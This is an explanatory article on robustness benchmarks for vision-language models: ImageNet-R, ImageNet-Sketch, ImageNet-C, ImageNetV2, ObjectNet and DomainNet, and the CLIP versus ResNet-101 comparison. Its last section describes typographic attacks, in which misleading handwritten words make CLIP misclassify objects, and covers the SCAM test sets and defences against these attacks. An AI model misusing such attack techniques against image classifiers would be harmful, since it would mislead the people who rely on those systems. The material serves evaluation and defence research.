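# Evaluating the robustness of vision-language models: benchmarks for renditions, sketches and misleading text, and how models are compared on them

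## What clean accuracy leaves out

Vision-language models are machine-learning models trained on images together with text. People use them to sort photographs, search picture collections by description and answer questions about images. Developers usually test them on ordinary photographs of objects, but a high score there does not guarantee a high score on pencil drawings of the same objects, or on photographs with the wrong word written across them. Robustness here means that a model keeps giving correct answers when the images change in ways that don't affect the correct answer. Measuring it requires special test sets, and comparing models on it requires knowing something about the images each model was trained on.

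### ImageNet and its photographs

Many of these test sets derive from ImageNet, a collection of labelled images that dates from 2009. Researchers mostly use a subset made for a 2012 competition, which has 1,000 classes of animals, plants, foods, tools and scenes. Each image has exactly one correct label (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The ImageNet (2012) competition page lists 1.2 million training images and another 150,000 photographs, collected from Flickr and search engines and labelled by hand. A random 50,000 of those photographs form the validation set, which researchers normally use to score their models because the labels of the other 100,000 are not public.

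Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on such ordinary test images. For *n* images with true labels *y* and predicted labels *ŷ*, it is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A clean accuracy of 76% therefore means 38,000 correct answers out of 50,000. The model gets one guess per image. The competition itself allowed five, so that a model would not lose the point for naming some other object that really was in the picture, and older publications often quote that more lenient figure.

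ImageNet contains very few drawings because its annotators were instructed to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc." (quoted in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020). A model could get nearly every validation image right and still fail on cartoons, and its clean accuracy would not show the failure.

Clean accuracy is an imprecise measure even for photographs. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024), in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, estimate that 15% to 21% of the validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class, although only one label counts as correct. One image labeled "computer mouse" also contains objects from at least 11 other classes. All the validation images labeled "canoe" show kayaks, and 34 of the 50 "planetarium" images show the same building in Buenos Aires. It seems unwise to read much into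 a difference of one or two percentage points between models on a test like this, but the differences that made robustness a prominent subject were many times larger.

### How a contrastive encoder classifies

A conventional ImageNet classifier has 1,000 outputs, one per class, and learns from labelled examples of each. A contrastive encoder has no fixed list of classes. It consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns text into a vector of the same length. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. SigLIP, a later model from Google, classifies in the same way.

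According to OpenAI's announcement of *CLIP*, the model is trained to predict which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets accompanied a given image in the training data. To do this well, its image and text networks must produce similar vectors for an image and its own text, and dissimilar vectors for an image and text from other images.

That is enough to classify images with no further training, a procedure known as zero-shot classification. The evaluator writes one sentence per class, such as "a photo of a banana", and the text network turns each sentence into a vector $t_k$. The image network turns the test image into a vector $v$. The prediction is the class whose sentence has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

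$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \cos(v, t_k), \qquad \cos(v, t_k) = \frac{v \cdot t_k}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t_k\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. In this invented example, there are three classes and each vector has three entries (real ones have hundreds). A photograph of a banana has the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0), and a pencil drawing of a banana has (0.36, 0.48, 0.8). All the vectors have length 1, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries.

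| Class sentence | Its vector | Similarity to the photograph | Similarity to the drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| a photo of a banana | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| a photo of a strawberry | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| a photo of a lighthouse | (0.28, 0, 0.96) | 0.22 | 0.87 |

The model labels the photograph "banana" by a wide margin and the drawing "strawberry". The sentences and their vectors are the same in both cases, but the pencil style has moved the image's vector far enough that another class ranks first. In a robust encoder, a change of style would move the vector only a little, or in a direction that does not affect the ranking of the classes.

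The class sentences are the whole classifier, so accuracy depends heavily on the class names. ImageNet has separate classes for "laptop" and "notebook" computers. Kisel and colleagues ran OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, on ImageNet's training images for both classes, and it labeled 35.8% of the laptop images "laptop" and 44.6% "notebook". A conventional classifier can learn accidental differences between the two sets of images, but a contrastive encoder has only the two words, which most people now use interchangeably. Two models with equal clean accuracy may therefore make quite different mistakes.

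### How a generative model differs

A generative vision-language model takes an image as input and answers in text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these systems, divides them into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects the two. The encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of each token depends on the tokens before it and, through the connecting mechanism, on the image:

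$$p(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid \text{image}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}, \text{image}).$$

LLaVA and Qwen-VL are two of Vo's examples.

A contrastive encoder gives a similarity score for every class, and the class with the highest score is its answer. A generative model asked to name the object might write "a ripe banana on a plate", or "fruit", or a paragraph. The evaluator has to decide whether to supply a list of options and how to turn the reply into one of the 1,000 labels. A generative model's accuracy therefore depends on the wording of the question and the scoring rule, as well as on how well the model recognizes objects. Wording can also affect contrastive encoders. OpenAI found that CLIP's accuracy was sensitive to the phrasing of the sentences used to describe the classes.

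### Distribution shift

Statisticians treat a dataset as a sample from a distribution, which is roughly a source that produces some kinds of images often and others rarely or never. Test images are in-distribution if they come from the same kind of source as the training images, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Distribution shift is the difference between the training and test sources. A shift benchmark is a test set that keeps the classes of a reference set, here ImageNet, but uses images that look different or were collected differently.

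Shift causes trouble because a model can learn patterns that hold only in its training set. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, give the example of telling a tortoise from a sea turtle. A person might look at the shape of the shell or the feet. But people tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a model can classify most photographs correctly from the background alone. This shortcut also works on test images from the same source, so it raises clean accuracy. It fails on a tortoise in the water and is no use for a line drawing on white paper.

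Whether an image is in-distribution or out-of-distribution depends on the model's training set. A test set of cartoons is a severe shift for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs but no shift for one trained on comic books.

Hendrycks and colleagues tested classifiers on ImageNet-R, their set of 30,000 renditions of objects, such as paintings, toys and embroidery, rather than ordinary photographs. A large ImageNet classifier, ResNeXt-101, got 57.5% of them wrong, while a version first trained on about a billion Instagram images with their hashtags got only 24.2% wrong. Because Instagram is full of artwork, the team concluded that they could not tell whether ImageNet-R was a real distribution shift for that model without examining its training images. They also pretrained a smaller classifier, ResNet-50, on a larger portion of ImageNet, which had about ten times the usual labelled data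 but no renditions. Its error on ImageNet-R fell only from 63.9% to 62.8%. These results suggest that the kind of image mattered more than the number, but they don't prove it, because the two experiments used different models and amounts of data.

### Four ways to change a test image

Some robustness tests change the style of depiction, so that the model has to recognise a banana in a painting or a sketch, for example. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch both do this. Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch from sketch-like images, matching the ImageNet validation set in classes and size. Both sets use new images, so their drawings have no matching photographs in ImageNet.

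To test a model on corrupted images, the evaluator damages the ordinary validation photographs by computer. The standard set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, simulated fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Because every damaged image has a clean original, any loss of accuracy must come from the damage.

A typographic attack adds writing that names something other than the object shown, such as a paper label reading "lighthouse" on a banana, and leaves the object itself unchanged. It can mislead only a model that has learned to connect written words with what they name. OpenAI reported that CLIP had learned to read text in images and that standard ImageNet models do not, so learning to read also made CLIP vulnerable to these attacks.

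Finally, there are adversarial perturbations, which are pixel changes chosen to make a particular model's error as large as possible. The attacker searches for these changes within a size limit, usually set so that a person would not notice them. Because the altered images depend on the model under attack and on the search method, this kind of testing is a field of its own.

A model can improve on one of these tests without improving much on another. Hendrycks and colleagues found that pretraining on more data helped greatly with ImageNet-C but hardly at all with ImageNet-R. Anyone who calls a model robust should therefore say which kind of change it is robust to.

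### CLIP and the ResNet-101

A result in the CLIP paper, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, made the subject prominent. Radford and colleagues (2021) compared their best zero-shot model with a ResNet-101, a conventional classifier trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. They chose the ResNet-101 because it had the same clean accuracy as their model, but the two models' accuracy differed greatly on five distribution-shift benchmarks.

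| Test set | What it contains | ResNet-101 (%) | CLIP (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | ordinary photographs | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | new photographs, collected the same way | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
| ObjectNet | photographs collected separately from ImageNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-R | renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
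| ImageNet-A | photographs chosen because they defeat a ResNet-50 | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

Both models are old, and these figures don't measure current systems. The largest gap, on ImageNet-A, is partly due to its makers selecting images that a close relative of the ResNet-101 got wrong. ImageNet-R uses only 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and its makers avoided pairs as hard to tell apart as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Even a ResNet-50 scores about 92% on photographs of those 200 classes, so CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R doesn't show that it handled renditions better than photographs. ImageNet-Sketch keeps all 1,000 classes, so its scores can be compared more directly with clean accuracy. CLIP's accuracy fell by 16 points from photographs to sketches, and the ResNet-101's fell by 51.

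Radford and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on CLIP's image vectors, using ImageNet's labelled photographs. Clean accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equated with roughly three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy across seven shift benchmarks fell slightly. ImageNet-R lost 4.7 points and ImageNet-Sketch lost 2.8. Of the seven, only ImageNetV2 gained much, and it was collected in the way most similar to ImageNet.

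OpenAI's explanation at the time was that conventional models "cheat", like a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past years' questions. CLIP had not trained on ImageNet's labelled examples, so it could not cheat in that way. This is plausible, and the experiment with the added classifier fits it. But although CLIP and the ResNet-101 were matched on clean accuracy, they differed in many other ways. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, by Fang, Wortsman and colleagues, lists several: CLIP trained on 400 million examples instead of 1.2 million, used a private collection of captioned images instead of the ImageNet training set, learned from language as well as images, and had a different training objective. Differences in architecture and model size could also have contributed to the gap in robustness.

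The difference in training images complicates the comparison most. ImageNet's annotators had excluded drawings, while CLIP learned from images and text found across the internet, where cartoons, sketches and pictures of toys are common. Radford and colleagues named the large and varied training set as a possible cause of the result. On MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits, CLIP reached only 88%, against 99.75% for people, and OpenAI attributed this to poor generalisation to images that the training data did not cover. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were out-of-distribution for the ResNet-101, but they may not have been for CLIP, and OpenAI had not released the 400 million training images that would settle this. The 51-point gap could mean that CLIP was more robust, or that it had trained on such images and the ResNet-101 had not.

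## Choosing image test sets: renditions, sketches and corruptions

The test sets in the CLIP comparison share class names with ImageNet, but their makers got the images in different ways. Some searched the web for particular styles, some paid people to take new photographs, and some corrupted existing ones. The method affects which objects appear in a set, how reliable its labels are, and what a score on it can mean.

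### ImageNet-R

Hendrycks and colleagues found most of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images on Flickr. They searched for a class name together with a style, as in "lighthouse cartoon". Other style words included "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "tattoo" and "video game". Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then picked out the images that showed the class. Finally, graduate students removed images with a wrong label or more than one label.

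The team chose the 200 classes from ImageNet's 1,000 so that the labels would be reliable and a model's mistakes would be glaring. They also needed classes with enough renditions, which were easier to find for strawberries than for radiators. A few classes, such as "triceratops", were a problem because ImageNet already had many renditions of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues' class list for ImageNet-R contains 112 animals, 31 of them dog breeds. A score on ImageNet-R therefore mostly reflects how well a model recognizes things people like to draw, carve or sew, and is weak evidence about household equipment. Some of the classes are also hard to tell apart, such as toy and standard poodles, or whippets and Italian greyhounds.

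In the first results, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of 200 classes and 63.9% on ImageNet-R, which covers the same classes. The team then tried several changes to the model or its training.

| Model | Error on photographs (%) | Error on renditions (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 |
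| with speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 | 54.0 |
| with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 51.8 |
| with style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 50.3 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 |
| with adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-152 (a larger model) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 51.9 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, the larger portion of ImageNet, hardly helped. Most of the other rows are data augmentation, or training on altered copies of the training images. AugMix chains simple random operations, such as shifting an image or reducing its number of colours. DeepAugment passes the image through a neural network that researchers have deliberately distorted. Style transfer repaints photographs in the manner of artworks, so part of its benefit could come from showing the model something close to the test style. But AugMix and DeepAugment did about as well without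 artworks, which suggests that varied textures are enough to help.

Using a larger model improved results about as much as adding one good augmentation method. The best model without Instagram pretraining was a large ResNeXt-101 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, and it still misclassified 47.9% of the renditions.

The gap in the last column can be misleading. The adversarially trained model, which was trained to withstand worst-case pixel changes, has the smallest gap in the table but also the highest error on renditions. Its gap is small because it became much worse at photographs.

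### ImageNet-Sketch

Wang and colleagues searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by the class name and restricted the results to black and white. They collected 100 images for each of the 1,000 classes and deleted by hand those that were irrelevant or showed a similar but different class. They wanted 50 images per class, as in the ImageNet validation set. Where fewer than 50 remained, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach that number.

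This padding makes classes with fewer original drawings weaker tests. If a class had 25 usable drawings and 25 mirror images of them, a model would see 50 test images but only 25 different drawings, and an error on one would probably recur on its copy. Rotation also adds a difficulty, since a drawing of a lighthouse on its side tests how a model handles unusual orientation as well as sketches.

Wang and colleagues give the size as 50,000 images, but *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) counts 50,889 in the set in circulation. The original results fit the larger number better. AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, classified 6,123 sketches correctly, which Wang and colleagues report as 12.04%. That implies a total of roughly 50,900.

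AlexNet classifies 56.5% of the validation photographs correctly, so it lost most of its accuracy on sketches. For example, it labelled an Afghan hound a mop, with 74% confidence, and a stethoscope a hook. Wang and colleagues suspect that it was matching local details, such as strands of fur or a curved tube, and ignoring the shape of the whole object.

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch overlap. Hendrycks and colleagues added line drawings from an earlier set to ImageNet-R, citing the paper by Wang and colleagues that introduced ImageNet-Sketch. They left out mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which they describe as incorrectly collected. ImageNet-Sketch has all of these flaws. It has about 50 drawings per class, so the 200 classes the two sets share could have supplied at most about 10,000 images, or a third of ImageNet-R. Good scores on both sets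 are therefore weaker evidence than good scores on two independent sets, and averaging the two scores counts the shared drawings twice.

### Four other sets

Four more sets change something other than style, or divide style more finely.

| Test set | What changes | Classes | Images | How its makers got the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | nothing on purpose | 1,000 | 10,000 | new Flickr photographs, chosen by ImageNet's original procedure |
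| ObjectNet | background, rotation and viewpoint | 313, of which 113 are in ImageNet | 50,000, of which 18,574 are in the shared classes | crowd workers took photographs with a phone app |
| DomainNet | style, in six separate groups | 345 | about 596,000 | image searches for a class and a style, plus doodles from an online game |
| ImageNet-C | image quality | 1,000 | 75 altered versions of the 50,000 validation photographs | software added 15 corruptions at five strengths |

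**ImageNetV2** was built to check whether years of testing on the same validation photographs had inflated clean accuracy. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period to ImageNet's and gave crowd workers much the same instructions as were used for ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new photographs, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. Newer models lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, whereas they should have lost the most if developers had tuned their models to the old photographs.

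The more likely cause is that the new photographs are a little harder. Each worker saw a grid of 48 candidate images and selected those that showed the class. Recht and colleagues built three versions of the test set that differ only in how often workers had selected the images.

| Version | Average share of workers who selected an image | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | 0.73 | −11.8 |
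| Threshold0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| TopImages | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three contain correctly labelled photographs from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last. The headline result comes from MatchedFrequency, the version closest to the original validation photographs, which workers selected 71% of the time. Even that match is in doubt, because Hendrycks and colleagues cite a later analysis that found a statistical bias in how the set was built and put the corrected drop at only 3.6%. An ImageNetV2 score is therefore hard to interpret unless the version is named, and a ten-point drop doesn't show that a model is fragile.

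**ObjectNet** makes it harder for a model to rely on background cues, such as recognising a sea turtle by the water around it. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues randomised the objects' backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, and their paper reports a 40–45% drop in performance relative to other benchmarks. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes that ObjectNet photographs also tend to contain more than one object, whereas many ImageNet scenes show a single isolated object.

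*ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticises the original tests for giving models the whole cluttered scene when the task was to name one object in it. A model that names the lamp beside the teapot has picked the wrong object, but it may still be able to recognise teapots. Some of the reported drop is therefore due to clutter, and cropping each image to the labelled object would help to separate this effect from failures of recognition. ObjectNet's licence forbids using the dataset to tune any model.

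**DomainNet** comes from research on adapting a model from one kind of image to another. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, collected clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and photographs by searching for phrases such as "aeroplane painting". Twenty annotators spent about 2,500 hours removing bad results, and an image stayed only if two of them agreed on it. That left 423,500 of 1.2 million images. The sixth group consists of 172,500 drawings by players of the game "Quick, Draw!", with exactly 500 per class. (The two figures add up to 596,000. A table in the paper prints 569,010, probably with two digits swapped.)

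DomainNet is useful mainly because it has the same 345 classes in every style, so a model can be scored separately on paintings, sketches and doodles, with DomainNet's own photographs as the reference. But many of the classes, such as "The Great Wall of China", are missing from ImageNet. A contrastive encoder can take the new class names, while an ImageNet classifier has to be tested on a subset of matching classes. The copy of DomainNet that comes with TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, is a cleaned version, and scores on it may differ from scores on the original.

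**ImageNet-C** is the only one of the four that contains no new photographs. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, chose corruptions from four families: noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as pixelation. Where they could, they varied the corruption from image to image, so each photograph has its own fog pattern, for example. They saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "noise" image also has slight compression damage. Regenerating the images without this compression makes the test slightly different.

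Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 corruptions, and to say so if they do, because the purpose is to test how well a model handles corruptions it was not trained on. They summarise the results in a single number, the mean corruption error. A full evaluation requires 3.75 million predictions.

### Photographs among the renditions

Searching for images in a particular style can also return images in other styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues inspected 1,000 images from each of 12 test sets and sorted them by texture into photographs, renditions and ambiguous cases. They counted an image as a photograph if it kept fine surface detail and as a rendition if its surfaces were flat or simplified. A tattoo on a clearly visible arm counted as ambiguous.

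| Test set | Photographs | Renditions | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 22 | 859 | 119 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 49 | 937 | 14 |
| DomainNet sketches | 24 | 942 | 34 |
| DomainNet clip art | 48 | 933 | 19 |
| DomainNet paintings | 101 | 795 | 104 |
| DomainNet infographics | 134 | 720 | 146 |
| DomainNet doodles | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| DomainNet photographs | 836 | 111 | 53 |

About a tenth of the images DomainNet labels as paintings are photographs, and a similar share of those it labels as photographs are renditions. For ImageNet-R, the estimated share of photographs depends on the method. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also trained a classifier to sort whole test sets, and at its ordinary setting it labeled 9.75% of ImageNet-R images as photographs, compared with 2.2% in the hand-checked sample. The hand count seems more trustworthy, since a sample of 1,000 gives a margin of error of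 only about one percentage point.

Stray photographs raise the score of a model that is weak on renditions, but do little for one that is strong on both. Take the ResNet-101 and CLIP, which scored 25.2% and 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. Suppose that 4.9% of the set is photographs and that both models get 76.2% of those right, as they do on the validation set. The ResNet-101's accuracy on the remaining images is then

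$$\frac{25.2 - 0.049 \times 76.2}{0.951} \approx 22.6\%.$$

With the same correction, CLIP scores 59.4%, so the gap between the two models grows from 35.0 points to 36.8. This flaw makes robust and fragile models look more alike than they are.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained one CLIP model only on photographs. Its average accuracy was 22.0% on seven rendition sets and 17.8% on cleaned versions of those sets. For a model trained on a mixture that included 16 million renditions, average accuracy rose from 41.5% on the original sets to 42.1% on the cleaned ones.

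The cleaned sets leave out a great many good images because the filter keeps only near-certain cases. ImageNet-R shrinks to 15,847 images, and ImageNet-Sketch shrinks to 34,564 and loses nine classes entirely. Only 59,353 of the 172,500 doodles remain, although every doodle in the hand-checked sample was a genuine drawing. The filter is built on CLIP, so it may also favour images that are easy for CLIP-like models to classify. It seems best to report scores on both the standard set, for comparison with older results, and the cleaned set.

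### Simulated and real blur

Software can generate any number of ImageNet-C images, but a model that copes only with simulated damage is of little use. Other researchers had suggested that gains on such images might not carry over to real ones. To test this, Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for class names with the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs, which they called Real Blurry Images, from 100 ImageNet classes. They then compared errors on these with average errors on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur.

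| Model | Error on simulated blur (%) | Error on real blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 65 | 58.7 |
| with ImageNet-21K pretraining | 59 | 54.8 |
| with AugMix | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 |
| with adversarial training | 74 | 71.6 |

The methods rank in much the same order in both columns. Those that helped with simulated blur also helped with real blur, and adversarial training hurt performance on both. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ImageNet-C is a reasonable substitute for real corruptions.

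However, DeepAugment and AugMix together removed 20 points of error on simulated blur but only 7 on real blur. The three models between 54% and 55% on real blur are too close to rank, because the margin of error with 1,000 images is about three points either way. The experiment gives some reason to trust ImageNet-C for deciding which of two models handles blur better, but less reason to trust it for predicting how much better. It tested only blur, so it gives no direct evidence about snow, fog or noise. All of the models were conventional classifiers, so it also doesn't show whether the pattern holds for vision-language models.

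### Which set for which question

| Question | Test set | Compare the score with |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model recognise objects in many artistic styles? | ImageNet-R | validation photographs of the same 200 classes |
| Does it recognise sketches across all of ImageNet's classes? | ImageNet-Sketch | the full validation set |
| Which style gives it the most trouble? | DomainNet | DomainNet's own photographs |
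| Does it cope with poor image quality? | ImageNet-C | the same photographs, undamaged |
| Does it depend on familiar backgrounds and viewpoints? | ObjectNet | validation photographs of the 113 shared classes |
| Does its clean accuracy hold up on new photographs? | ImageNetV2 | the full validation set |

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R are a sensible pair for testing robustness to renditions, even though they share some drawings. ImageNet-Sketch covers every ImageNet class in a single style, while ImageNet-R covers fewer classes in many styles. DomainNet is worth the extra work when each style needs a separate score.

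Running only one of these sets can be badly misleading, because a method that raises accuracy on one can sharply lower it on another. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, tested 23 methods that adjust CLIP's predictions using the unlabelled test images. One of them, BCA, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R from 74.0% to 75.3% and on ImageNetV2 from 60.9% to 63.1%, but lowered it on ImageNet-Sketch from 46.1% to 35.8% and on ImageNet-C from 25.5% to 3.9%.

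Some shifts, such as a change of country, are missing from all six sets, so a model for use in a new country also needs test images from that country. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to identify types of business from Google Street View pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Its error was 27.2% on new pictures from those countries and 56.7% on pictures from France. Error rose by less than two points when the pictures came from an older camera or an earlier year. AugMix, which had helped with both renditions and blur, reduced the error on French pictures only to 55.4%.

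The test sets become less informative as models' scores approach the maximum. Huang and colleagues' figures are recent, but they are for CLIP ViT-B/16, a small encoder from 2021 that researchers still use as a common baseline, and leading encoders score higher.

| Test set | CLIP ViT-B/16 (%) | With the best adaptation method for that set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation set | 66.7 | 71.1 |
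| ImageNetV2 | 60.9 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.1 | 52.1 |
| ImageNet-C (average) | 25.5 | 30.9 |

The best CLIP model of 2021 scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R and 60.2% on ImageNet-Sketch. That left at most about 11 points to gain on ImageNet-R, and differences of a point or two between strong encoders are hard to interpret. ImageNet-Sketch left about 40 points, so it is likely to separate strong models better, although a perfect score is impossible because some of its images are mislabelled or completely black. The small CLIP scores by far its lowest on ImageNet-C, which contains damaged photographs of the same objects that it recognises two times out of three in clean photographs.

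## Choosing typographic test sets and reading their results

Researchers use photographs of typographic attacks to test how a model responds when someone puts the wrong word beside an object, which none of the six image sets measures. Each photograph has two candidate answers, the object and the written word, so a score on these photographs means something different from ImageNet accuracy.

### Why a model trained on captions learns to read

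A contrastive encoder is trained to pick out the text that came with each image. Web images often contain writing that their captions repeat, such as the title on a book cover or the name over a shop. An image network that recognises the letters will match those images to their captions more often, so training rewards reading as well as recognising objects. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trace both abilities to this training objective.

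The encoder represents the whole picture with one vector, which both the object and the writing affect. In the earlier invented example, a photograph of a banana had the vector (0.8, 0.6, 0). Suppose that a note reading "lighthouse" raises the third entry, and a larger note raises it further.

| Test image | Its vector | Similarity to "a photo of a banana" | Similarity to "a photo of a lighthouse" |
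|---|---|---|---|
| banana | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.96 | 0.22 |
| banana with a small note | (0.64, 0.48, 0.6) | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| banana with a large note | (0.48, 0.36, 0.8) | 0.58 | 0.90 |

The banana is equally visible in all three pictures. If the model has only these two classes to choose from, it barely gets the second picture right and calls the third a lighthouse.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) discovered that text in an image can mislead CLIP while studying the model's internal units for *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. The paper credits Alec Radford with first noticing that CLIP was learning to read and with suggesting attacks that use text. OpenAI described one unit that responded to both pictures of piggy banks and the string "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. Handwriting also worked, as in an example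 reported by the technology site The Decoder, where CLIP classified an apple with a note reading "iPod" as an iPod.

Later experiments support this explanation by interfering with CLIP's ability to read. CLIP's image network contains many attention heads, small units that pass information between parts of the picture. Liu, Ye and colleagues found that some heads respond mainly to writing. When they stopped these heads from collecting information from the image, accuracy under attack improved by up to 46.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1%. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, also reduced the effect of misleading words by suppressing text-related features. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, found hundreds of components that had an unexpected influence on CLIP's predictions, including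 some that respond to written text.

It is less clear whether the models encode a word's meaning or mostly the visual texture of its letters. To separate the two, Wang and Ma (2025), in *Textural or Textual*, built a set of word pairs containing synonyms, which look different, and words that look alike but differ in meaning. For generative models, meaning seems to matter more. In *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), two such models averaged 57.1% accuracy on 600 attacked images. Changing how the words looked, for example by blurring or rotating them, raised accuracy to 64.6%. Changing what they meant raised it to 86.6%, close to the 88.9% that the models scored with no attack. But two of the five changes of meaning deleted or covered the text, so part of that gain could come from removing the writing.

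### The photographic test sets

Most researchers add misleading words to existing images by computer, but four test sets contain photographs of misleading words that were physically in the scene. The counts below come from *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the largest of the four.

| Test set | Images | Objects | Attack words |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT (2022) | 110 | 89 | 87 |
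| Materzyńska and colleagues' set (2022) | 180 | 20 | 8 |
| RTA-100 (2023) | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| SCAM (2025) | 1,162 | 660 | 206 |

The three older sets all come from researchers who were also proposing defences, and PAINT has the same name as one of those defences. PAINT has a good variety of words but only 110 images, so results on it have a wide margin of error. The second set has only eight attack words, so a model that happens to handle two or three of them unusually well will look more robust than it is. RTA-100 is nearly as large as SCAM but covers far fewer objects, with an average of ten images per object compared with fewer than two in SCAM.

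Nine people took SCAM's photographs with different smartphones, in homes, shops and streets. The attack words, all in English, range from "knife" and "zebra" to traffic phrases such as "no left turn". Of the 660 object labels, 437 appear only once. The number of distinct objects is somewhat lower than 660, because the list includes both "chess board" and "chessboard", and both "tomato" and "tomatoes".

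The published list of attack words also contains "mountaxin", "curtaxin" and "staxirs". Somebody probably corrected "tai" to "taxi" throughout and changed "mountain", "curtain" and "stairs" by accident. Anyone running SCAM should check whether the downloaded labels have the same errors. If so, the model has to choose between an object and a string that isn't a word, which would make those images too easy.

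### Three versions of each photograph

Each SCAM image is a photograph of an object next to a sticky note, on which the photographer has written an unrelated word, such as "taxi" beside a clock. The team made two more versions of each image. In NoSCAM, they covered the word with the note's own colour, leaving the note blank. In SynthSCAM, they digitally added the same word back in a standard typeface and the colour of the original ink.

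The object, background, lighting and note are the same in all three versions. If a model answers "clock" when the note is blank and "taxi" when it has writing on it, the cause can't be the camera angle, the note's position or the clutter in the room. The difference between the NoSCAM and SCAM scores therefore estimates the effect of the writing. With only the attacked photographs, a low score could also mean that the objects were hard to recognise.

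The comparison is between a misleading word and no word, so it doesn't show whether harmless writing would also cause errors. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) included random words as a control in a different task, deciding whether an image is AI-generated. The random words caused some errors, but misleading labels consistently caused more.

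### A choice between two answers

Westerhoff and colleagues score contrastive encoders using zero-shot classification with only two possible answers, the object and the attack word. Each answer's text vector is an average over a range of sentences such as "a photo of a clock". Random guessing would score 50%, so a lower score means that the model chooses the attack word more often than the object. At 34%, it chooses the word for about two images in three.

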